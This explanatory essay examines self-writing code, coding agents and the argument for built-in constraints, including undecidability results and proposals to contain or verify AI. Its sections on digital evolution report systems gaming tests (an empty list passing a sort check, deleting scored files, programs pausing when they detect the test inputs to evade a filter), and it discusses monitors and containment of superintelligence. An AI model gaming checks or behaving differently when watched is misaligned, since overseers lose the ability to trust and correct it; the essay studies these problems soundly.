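# Self-writing code, unforeseen situations and the case for built-in constraints

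## What is self-writing code, and what argument is made about it?

Self-writing code is software that writes programs, including software that rewrites itself. Engineers have worked on it since the 1940s, usually calling it automatic programming, a term for any method by which a machine produces a program from a higher-level description of what someone wants. For most of that time, it was mainly a subject for specialists in programming languages. It became a safety issue once machine-written programs began to act on real files and networks, often before anyone had read them line by line. An argument from machine ethics then applies. The argument is that such code is inventive but hard to predict, and because nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet, it needs built-in limits that can assess new ones.

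### From compilers to coding agents

One of the earliest proposals for automatic programming was a modest one from Saul Gorn, at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Programmers in the 1940s punched holes in paper tape by hand, and Gorn asked whether a machine could punch the right holes from a short written code. Programmers now call such a device an assembler. In the 1950s "automatic programming" came to mean compilers, which translate a language such as Fortran into the processor's own instructions. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, described the goal as a moving target and thought Fortran was arguably a bigger step than anything after it. The software engineer David Parnas had made the point more critically in 1985, when he argued that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

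In Parnas's view, nothing very new happens when a machine "writes" a program, because a person still states what they want, in a new notation, and software then translates that statement into code. This describes a compiler well, since a compiler chooses where in memory to keep a number but the source text determines the program's behaviour. The description becomes less accurate as the person's statement gets shorter.

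Program synthesis starts from a formula that describes the required result, instead of a procedure for computing it. Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957, and in 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published a method for extracting a program from a proof. For example, to find the larger of two numbers, x and y, the formula requires only that the answer equal x or y and be at least as large as both. The prover splits this goal into two cases. The answer is x when y is no larger than x, and y when x is smaller than y. The finished proof contains the program "if x < y then y, otherwise x". Nobody told the machine to compare the numbers, yet the program meets the formula for every pair, including pairs nobody considered. Many later synthesisers use a loop instead. A generator proposes a program that works on the inputs collected so far, and a checker searches for an input on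 which it fails. If the checker finds one, that input is added to the collection and the generator tries again. The loop ends when the checker finds none.

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, doesn't need the proof. It breeds a population of candidate programs and keeps those that score best on a test. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text and code that generate both, then removed the need for the formal statement as well. This was a large change, because Rich and Waters had judged conversation in ordinary English to be far beyond the artificial intelligence of 1992. They also thought that no system could in practice run without human help, work in every field and serve people who don't program, so each research programme had to give up one of the three.

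Coding agents attempt all three at once. A coding agent is an LLM joined to tools with which it edits files, runs programs and acts on the results. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, that such a system also selects what information to fetch and how to check its own changes, and that even a failed repair can guide its next attempt. The person using the agent may supply only one sentence of instruction. English has in a sense become the higher-level language, as Parnas could reply, but an English sentence does not determine what the resulting program does in the way that Fortran source does, and some of the choices it leaves open matter a good deal to the person who typed it.

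Most figures on how much code AI now writes come from companies that sell AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written over 80% of its merged code (code accepted into the main codebase) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a newer figure of more than 90% of contributions in September 2026, taken from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Google claimed in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

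All of these numbers are self-reported, and the two from Anthropic may not measure the same thing, since the earlier one counts lines merged to production and the later one counts "contributions". They also measure volume, and Anthropic itself warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since called the 75% figure "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. There is less evidence from outside these companies. EconoTimes notes that respondents to a Sonar survey estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

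### The parts of a coding agent, in one example

Suppose that a developer's laptop is nearly full, and she types to a coding agent: "Free up some disk space."

The LLM alone can only produce text. The harness is ordinary software around the LLM that gives it tools, context and instructions. It sends the model the developer's sentence and a description of the available commands. The model produces a command that lists the largest folders, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model produces the next command. After a few rounds, the model writes a short program that deletes every file over 100 megabytes that nobody has opened for ninety days, although the developer specified neither number.

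Her sentence is the specification, which states what the program should do. A specification can also be a formula, such as one defining the larger of two numbers, or a set of tests. Each test checks one chosen piece of behaviour. A test here might check that the laptop ends with at least 20 more gigabytes free. Suppose that the large, long-unopened files include the only copy of her wedding photographs. This is a contingency, a situation the program may encounter in which its actions matter. The program could delete the photographs and still pass the test. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system meets the letter of a test or goal without doing what people wanted.

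A constraint limits what the agent may do on the way to the goal. A fixed constraint, such as "Delete nothing outside the cache folder", applies a test that its author settled in advance. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a file is in the cache folder, which holds temporary files that programs can recreate. A judging constraint, such as "Delete nothing the owner would miss", requires something to assess each case, perhaps from the file names, whether a second copy exists, and some model of what people care about. Engineers can place a constraint in the model's training, in the instructions that the harness supplies, or in a run-time monitor, a separate program that watches the agent as it runs and stops or replaces forbidden actions.

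Constraints that require judgement are already in commercial use. In October 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, to stop it from recreating existing video games, even under a new name. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that original games and games within a known genre remain allowed. The agent must therefore judge whether a game is a copy or a genre piece, which it cannot determine by comparing file locations. Addy Osmani, of Anthropic's technical staff, asked users to report cases where the agent refused to work on material they owned, so the company evidently expected some of the judgements to be wrong.

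### Writing programs and rewriting oneself

The clean-up program changes the laptop but not the agent. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between an agent modifying code and an agent modifying itself. They count a change as "self-evolution" only if it persists and alters how the agent solves later tasks, and they set four tests. The change must affect a component of the agent, and it must come from the agent's own coding experience. The agent must keep the change and use it in later work, and a comparison with the earlier version must show an improvement. AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, fails the first test because it improves the program for the task. Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own output, also fails the first test.

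A very small change can qualify even though AlphaEvolve does not. For example, after cleaning the laptop, the agent might save a note to itself, "on this machine, clear the video folder first", which the harness loads at the start of every later job. The note contains no code, but it changes how the agent does the next clean-up. Zhou and colleagues class such notes, along with skills and tools, as "assets", the shallowest place for a change. Changes to the harness or the agent's workflow are deeper, and changes to the model's parameters are the deepest. Deeper changes can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

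Requiring improvement makes sense in a survey of progress, but it excludes a case that matters for safety, in which the agent keeps a bad lesson. The lesson would be bad if, for example, this developer edits films for a living and needs the video folder. The broader term "self-modifying agent" covers any system that changes its own code or instructions in a way that affects how it handles later tasks, for better or worse.

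Anthropic's situation falls between the two kinds of system. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which trains the next Claude, so its work feeds into its successor, but people still direct that work. Infobae makes this distinction and quotes Anthropic as saying it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Pichai likewise told an interviewer that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself, according to Hindustan Times.

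### The argument

Set out in order, the argument has three steps.

1. Generated code is unpredictable. The person who asks for a program cannot say beforehand which program will come back, or everything that it will do.
2. Nobody can list all the situations that the code will meet, so nobody can write down the right response to each.
3. The code therefore needs built-in constraints that can evaluate new cases for themselves.

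The last two steps of the argument predate coding agents. In 2009 the ethicist Wendell Wallach made both in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, writing about what he and Colin Allen called "(ro)bots", meaning physical robots and software agents alike. He held that designers of a simple application can anticipate everything it will encounter and program the responses, but that any (ro)bot likely to meet circumstances they could not anticipate will need some way to explicitly evaluate its possible actions. He added that moral restraints should be integral to a complex system's foundations, not an add-on. His reasoning does not depend on who or what wrote the code. The claim about unpredictability adds a reason to think that machine-written programs belong with the complex (ro)bots rather than the simple applications.

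J. Storrs Hall came closer to the present case in *Ethics for Machines* (2000), where he expected machines whose behaviour would be an "emergent and to some extent unforeseeable result" of decisions by many people "and ultimately by other machines". The clean-up program fits that description well, since a model chose its rules and another may have written parts of the harness that runs the program.

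Rich and Waters reached a similar conclusion about programming without considering ethics. They listed the belief that requirements can be complete among the myths of automatic programming. One sentence can describe a withdrawal from a cash machine, for example, but a complete requirement would have to list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the bank's computer and the lines between them, and specify how to handle each. They concluded that an automatic programming system must make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of a request. Like Wallach, they were asking for judgement, but to do the job well rather than to know when to hold back.

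### Where the argument could fail

Unpredictable code and situations that can't all be listed in advance are separate problems, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A program can meet a case that nobody listed even if its author understands it perfectly, and a very inventive program can run in a setting as limited as a board game, where a few rules cover everything that can happen. Unpredictability also comes in degrees. The developer may have no idea which program the agent will write, but if the operating system blocks that program from everything outside the cache folder, she knows her photographs will survive.

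This points to a gap between the second step and the third. A simple rule can cover every case even if nobody can list them all. "Delete nothing outside the cache folder" covers every file on the laptop, including files that do not exist yet. To get from situations that cannot be listed to constraints that involve judgment, the argument also needs the premise that some harms cannot be prevented by a rule of this kind without preventing the useful work too. This is clearly true in some cases. If the cache folder holds only three gigabytes, the rule protects the photographs but leaves the laptop nearly full. How often real work runs into this problem is an empirical question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

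Even where a fixed rule falls short, a constraint that uses judgment may not do better. It could wrongly classify the photographs as duplicates of an album stored elsewhere. A badly written fixed rule at least fails the same way each time, and an engineer can read it to see why. A constraint that uses judgment may fail in exactly the unfamiliar cases it was meant to handle.

Alternatively, the agent could stop and ask the developer before it deletes anything. That works as long as somebody has time to answer, but Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company. Wallach named a more drastic option, to stop extending autonomous systems to ever more activities.

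A self-modifying agent may be able to rewrite whatever constraints engineers build into it. For a related reason, Hall doubted that special instructions to protect people would last in machines cleverer than their makers. An external monitor whose files the agent cannot reach may be harder for the agent to remove, though it is the kind of add-on that Wallach advised against.

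## Why do program-writing systems produce code that nobody foresaw?

The argument for built-in constraints starts from the claim that generated code is unpredictable. Much of that unpredictability arises because people don't choose the program themselves. A person decides what counts as success and writes a test for it, and a search procedure then tries programs until one passes. Usually many programs would pass, including some that the person would never have thought of and some that she would have rejected on sight.

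The number of possible programs is enormous even when the programs are very short. If a language has 50 instructions and a program is a sequence of 20, there are 50^20 possible programs, or about 9.5 × 10^33. A computer that tested a billion every second would need around 3 × 10^17 years to try them all, roughly 20 million times the age of the universe. Nobody can check them all for unwelcome programs in advance, and the search needs some way of moving towards better programs without trying every one.

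### Breeding programs

Genetic programming writes code by imitating natural selection. Suppose the task is to work out the length of a planet's year from its perihelion and aphelion, its smallest and greatest distances from the Sun. The computer first generates a population of perhaps several hundred random programs. It runs each one on planets whose years astronomers already know, and scores it by how close it comes. This scoring rule, called the fitness function, is the main place where the designer states what she wants. Nearly all the first programs score terribly, but some are slightly less bad, and the computer picks parents mostly from those.

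The computer then makes new programs by crossover and mutation. Crossover combines parts of two parent programs. If one parent computes (perihelion + aphelion) × 3 and the other computes √aphelion ÷ 7, crossover might replace "aphelion" in the second with the sum from the first, which gives √(perihelion + aphelion) ÷ 7. Mutation makes a small random change, such as turning the 7 into a 12. The computer scores the new programs and repeats the cycle until one is good enough or time runs out.

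Nobody needs to know, at any stage, why a program scores well. Kendall (2018), in *Evolutionary computation has been promising self-programming machines for 60 years*, notes that the resulting program can work perfectly and still be a mystery to a human programmer. He gives this as one reason businesses had barely adopted the technique.

### One evolved program, taken apart

*Automatic programming, an example*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a real attempt at the planetary problem. The attempt used a program called Critticall, which received the perihelion, aphelion and orbital period of the eight planets and Pluto. Critticall uses a simpler method than the one above, with no crossover. It changes commands at random, throws away any change that causes a syntax error or a crash, and keeps a changed program if its error is no larger than the smallest so far.

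The author also barred the search from accessing two variables. If it could have used the true orbital period, it would soon have produced a program that copied the answer. If it could have altered the error score, a single line setting the score to minus a million would have beaten any program that calculated the period. Two fixed constraints were enough to prevent these shortcuts because the author had thought of both.

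After several hours the search had produced twelve lines of code. According to the post, its results were accurate to within 1.1% for the nine bodies in the table and to within 3.2% for Halley's comet and six asteroids that the search had not used. The code is very hard to follow. It uses the name "aphelion" for quantities that have nothing to do with aphelion, and it uses the number 12 in four different roles. People commenting on the post eventually untangled it. The table shows the calculation for Earth in ordinary decimals and omits two steps.

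| What the program does | Value for Earth |
|---|---|
| Adds perihelion and aphelion, in thousands of kilometres | 299,196 |
| Doubles the sum twice and shifts it 12 binary places, which together divide it by 1,024 | 292.2 |
| Subtracts one twelfth | 267.8 |
| Multiplies the result by its own square root | 4,383 |
| Divides by 12 | 365.3 days |

Multiplying a number by its own square root raises it to the power 3/2. The semi-major axis is the average of the two distances, so the sum in the first row is twice the semi-major axis. The program therefore computes a constant times the semi-major axis to the power 3/2. This is Kepler's third law, under which the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis. The other arithmetic only converts kilometres into days.

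The two missing steps have no basis in astronomy. They switch on or flip the binary digits worth 8 and 4 in the intermediate results. One of them raises Mercury's value from 104 to 108 before the multiplication, but it can never add more than 12, so it barely changes Pluto's value of over 10,000. Commenters judged both steps to be overfitting, meaning they match quirks of these nine rows and would not help with new data. One commenter's compiler did not reproduce the reported errors, so the exact percentages are doubtful. However, the underlying formula is easy to check, and it correctly gives Mercury a year of 88.0 days.

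Another commenter ran the table through a different search tool, which returned 0.01239 × aphelion. That formula is almost exactly right for Pluto but gives Earth a year of 1,884 days. The tool probably measured errors in days, so a small percentage error on Pluto outweighed a huge one on Earth. Critticall's score included a term for percentage error. Such a scoring choice is easy to overlook, but here it may have determined whether the search found a law of physics.

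### Surprises from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolved programs, simulated creatures and robots that surprised the researchers who made them. Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

Several stories concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and counting how many tests each version passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files,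 after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. A third team limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and got programs that slept forever.

In a 1997 case, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced near-perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

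Charles Ofria was breeding self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying themselves any faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while, then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. He varied the inputs, and programs evolved that used their faster copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population. His filter was a fixed constraint, and evolution produced faster-copying programs that passed two versions of it without anyone intending that.

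Some surprises were welcome. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

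Program-writing systems can surprise people because a search tends to return whichever passing solutions are most common or easiest to reach, while people tend to expect the ones they already know how to design. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected a well-known design that steers smoothly, but many of the robots spun their way there. They found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while few had the delicate balance needed for smooth steering.

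Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, dropped the designer's habits to see what a search would find. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, built from 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip, with 1,800 bits setting their wiring and functions. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to distinguish. Many people thought it couldn't be done. Thompson bred 50 configurations at a time for 5,000 generations, testing every one on the real chip, and in two to three weeks he had a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

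Only 32 of the cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted on neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. It worked across the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution but began to work less well outside it, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

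Thompson's explanation applies to software too. No engineer can calculate every interaction in a circuit, so engineers split a design into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, which keeps the design simple enough to understand. A search that selects designs only by their results doesn't need those restrictions, and most of the designs open to it are ones no engineer would consider.

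### Language models choose familiar lines and unfamiliar routes

A large language model, by contrast, is trained on code that people wrote, so the lines it proposes mostly look like lines that people write. In the clean-up program from the laptop example, the commands that list a folder, read a date and delete a file all appear in many other scripts. The developer could not have foreseen how the agent would combine them. Longer tasks involve more such choices. An agent that takes 30 steps, with three sensible options at each, can follow about 2 × 10^14 routes, and every step on each route may look ordinary.

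A large project from this year shows the difference. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude agents to translate Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript, from one programming language (Zig) into another (Rust). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Sumner asked for a close translation and got one. He finds that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new. But he didn't foresee how the agents would interfere with each other's work. About two minutes into the main run, one agent set aside all the unsaved work in a shared folder, another brought it back, and then a command discarded it. Programmers working alone use these commands every day, but Sumner responded with a fixed rule that banned the agents from using them.

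Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve puts a language model inside an evolutionary search. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the model takes some of the better programs in a population and rewrites parts of them, which replaces random mutation. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with top scores return to the population. (The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to an agent's own code.)

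AlphaEvolve provides good evidence that such searches find new and useful things. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its improvements to data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiled code. Other researchers have used the system to prove new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. A program that beats the best published result can't be a copy of it, although it may well combine known ideas. The ability isn't limited to one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, though AlphaEvolve's scores came from published reports rather than new runs.

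Better generators haven't made tests easier to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules needed to steer it to valid solutions. GenProg's users had the same problem when their tests accepted an empty list.

### Wiener and Samuel

People were arguing about whether such results should count as surprises long before any of these systems existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. He argued that machines that learn can go beyond what their designers foresaw, and may act so fast that human criticism comes too late. One of his examples was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to play better than Samuel did. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later. He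 argued that a machine has no will of its own and, barring a malfunction, puts out only what people put in. He said that any goals it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's goals by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel was right about where the surprises come from. The sorting test accepted an empty list, and Kepler's law was already in the table of planets. Researchers could usually trace a strange result to something in the test or the simulator, which they could then correct. These results can be explained without assuming that the machine wants anything, and Samuel's view also leaves responsibility with the people who wrote the test.

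Even if a program's output follows from what people put in, those people may not have been able to foresee it. Every theorem of geometry follows from the axioms, but mathematicians still had to discover the theorems. Feldt could have found the overflow by reading his simulator, but he had no reason to look for it until the search exploited it. Thompson's circuit is even harder to reconcile with Samuel's argument, because it relied on physical effects in the silicon that Thompson never specified and could not fully identify afterwards. What people put into a language model includes the writing of an enormous number of strangers. Wiener has the stronger argument on whether the designer can know the behaviour in advance, which is the question that matters for constraints.

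### Unpredictable, or only unread?

As Wiener's worry about speed suggests, a good deal of generated code is unforeseen only because nobody has read it. This reason is more ordinary than the one Lehman and colleagues note, which is that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them, however much care they take.

The Bun translation added just over a million lines in eleven days, with about 64 agents running at peak. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would have needed nearly twelve days to read it. Sumner read parts of the code himself and otherwise relied on a test suite with over a million checks and on other Claude instances used only to find faults in each change. He knows of 19 things that worked before the translation and broke after it, all since fixed. The new version also repairs 128 older bugs.

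Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside an "assert", a check that a condition holds. Zig does that work in every version of the program, but Rust removes the equivalent check from the version that users receive, so the work was removed too. A Rust programmer who stopped at that line could have predicted this, but a line that looks right is easy to skim past.

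*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer. The company reached the target in about ten months, and by then AI had written around 90% of the changes. The number of changes per human reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company did not have to reverse or repair merged changes more often than before, which is evidence that less human reading did not cause a large increase in faults, although this measure includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

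Some researchers at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individual remarks, gathered to support a proposal, and they don't show how common the habit is. The paper argues, more persuasively, that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

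Reading more of the unread code would help, but it takes effort. Several programmers studied the twelve lines of the Kepler program and still argued about whether it divided by 1,024 or 4,096. People may also lose the ability to read code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help came away worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance, and that development of any piece stops if nobody can. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes such understanding a condition of continuing development.

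## Can anyone tell in advance what a generated program will do?

If people can't read all the generated code, perhaps software could check it for them. The developer with the full laptop would like a checker that takes any clean-up program and reports, before the program runs, whether it will ever delete a file. No checker can be right about every program, and the proof is short enough to give in full. But the result is only about checkers that must handle every program, and writers on AI often take it to mean more than that.

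### A perfect checker would solve the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a method existed, called HALTS, someone could use it to write a program called CONTRARY. CONTRARY takes the text of a program and uses HALTS to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. CONTRARY then does the opposite, running forever if HALTS predicts a stop and stopping if HALTS predicts an endless run. When CONTRARY is given its own text, whatever HALTS predicts is wrong, so HALTS can't exist.

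A perfect checker for file deletion fails for the same reason. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program W with two steps:

1. Simulate P on x, using a pretend disk so that nothing P does can touch a real file.
2. When the simulation finishes, delete the file notes.txt.

W reaches the second step only if P halts, so W deletes a file exactly when P halts on x. A perfect checker for "this program never deletes a file" could therefore examine W to determine whether P halts on x. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P and x. For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether W will delete notes.txt, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1742.

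Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation of the result in 1953. He proved that if a yes-or-no question about what a program computes has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer it correctly for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, and a few lines of code can check whether a program contains the word "delete". *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) illustrates Rice's theorem with a property very close to the developer's, that a program "leaves this part of the memory untouched". Strictly, the theorem is about how a program's output depends on its input, so it covers memory and files only if they count as output. The proof with W doesn't need that assumption.

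### What the proof leaves possible

For every proposed checker, there is some program on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer, but that program may differ from one checker to the next. Many programs are easy to judge, and Manna and Waldinger's method produces a proof along with each program.

Undecidability theorems limit what one method can do across a whole class of programs, but they don't establish how hard any particular program or AI model is to predict. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks this when it concludes from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", which is false of a program that adds two numbers. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar error when it concludes from undecidability theorems that any sufficiently powerful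 AI model will be unpredictable.

A checker also becomes possible if its users ask for less. The proof shows that no checker can always give an answer, never approve a program that deletes files, and never reject one that doesn't. Engineers can give up the last requirement and reject any program the checker can't prove safe within, say, a minute. A very crude version would reject any program that contains a delete command or any means of running other code. It would never approve a program that deletes files, but it would reject every useful clean-up program, as well as W in cases where P runs forever and notes.txt is safe. Working verifiers do much better, but they still reject some harmless programs.

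We can also sometimes prevent a harmful action without predicting whether a program would attempt it. If the operating system blocks W from everything outside the cache folder, notes.txt is safe whether or not P halts.

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with n bits of memory, counting the disk, can be in at most 2^n different states. If it receives no new input, each state determines the next, so within 2^n steps the program either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A checker could run the program until one of these happens and record whether it deleted anything. New input adds branches to follow, but the number of states is still finite. The developer's question therefore has a computable answer for every program on her laptop, but there are too many states for this method to be practical. Just 300 bits give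 about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop's disk holds trillions of bits.

### Can computation contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They describe the AI as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They call the AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D will harm humans.

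Their proof has the same structure as the one about notes.txt. A program called HaltHarm runs an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any algorithm, and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when the Turing machine halts. A perfect Harm function would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such function exists.

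This is a sound theorem about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes the HarmHumans routine. The proof requires a machine that will carry out any program it receives, including one that ends in HarmHumans. The ability to simulate any program isn't enough. If a computer had that ability but its only connection to the world was a small lamp, nobody would have to solve the halting problem to know that the lamp wouldn't hurt anyone. The proof therefore assumes that engineers couldn't keep a superintelligence's calculations from leading to harmful acts, which is the main disagreement in the debate about containment.

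The definition of "containable" is also very demanding, because the control strategy must allow every harmless run. A guard that let the machine act only with a proof of safety could protect everybody and still not meet the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that the most secure method might make the AI useless. This seems to me the serious objection to such a guard, but their theorem doesn't show how much usefulness would be lost.

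The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called containment impossible, while the abstract of the published 2021 version limits that claim to "total containment". The published version also adds that approximate methods would leave, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't distinguish between accepting harmful programs and rejecting harmless ones. A guard that rejects every program it can't prove safe makes only the second kind of error, as long as its definition of harm is right.

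Alfonseca and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't rest on the theorem. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has a property, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They think a machine built to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. This is a prediction about engineering, and it could turn out to be right.

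They also use "busy beavers" to show how hard tiny programs can be to analyse. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. The five-state champion, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, but people still resolved every machine of this size. However, it took 35 years to confirm the champion, even though each of these machines has only ten rules.

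### Machines built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can check an arbitrary AI. It argues that engineers should instead start with a finite set of components and operations that they have proved safe, and build only systems whose safety follows from the way the parts fit together. Engineers would still have infinitely many such systems to choose from. NASA researchers Johnson and Butler had given similar advice about aircraft computers in *Design for Validation*, which held that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

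Melo and colleagues assume there is a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network always stops after a fixed amount of calculation, so if its input is L bits long, a checker could run all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function to each result. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 2^784 inputs, or about 10^236, which is too many to run. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs while the system is in use, and returning a harmless substitute whenever the judge function returns False. Every output the system returns then satisfies the judge function, without anyone having to verify the network.

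They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the judge function. Judging is also harder when the output is a program. A judge can assess a command to delete one named file fairly directly, but if a coding agent submits a program W, deciding whether W will ever delete a file is the original problem again. Like any other checker, the judge would have to reject programs it couldn't prove safe.

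Loops are also a problem because an agent can keep calling a language model, perhaps without end, even if the model stops after each reply. A judge that sees one reply at a time doesn't assess the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every run to finish, for example with a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of the system decidable as well.

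This is not true in general. Consider a program Q that takes a whole number n, simulates P for n steps on a pretend disk, and deletes notes.txt if P has finished by then. Q stops for every n, but it deletes the file for some n if and only if P halts. So no method can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe on all inputs. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) gives further examples from the primitive recursive functions, a class whose programs always halt. No method can decide, for every program in this class, whether two different inputs ever produce the same output. Rice's theorem does fail for this class, because some properties are decidable. For instance, one can find out what such a program does on the input 5 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable.

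The claim becomes true if every run has a limit fixed in advance. An agent that takes at most 1,000 steps and reads a limited amount of text at each one can receive only finitely many inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues' step counter provides such a limit. Their alternative, a goal that includes a penalty that grows with time, is weaker. It makes stopping the better choice for a system that faithfully pursues the goal, but their paper is mainly about systems that may not be pursuing the goal their designers gave them.

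Even with a ceiling on the number of steps, the check may take too long to run. They give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 38 million years to run that many. They also make clear that a system that halts may still be misaligned, because being able to decide a question doesn't guarantee a welcome answer.

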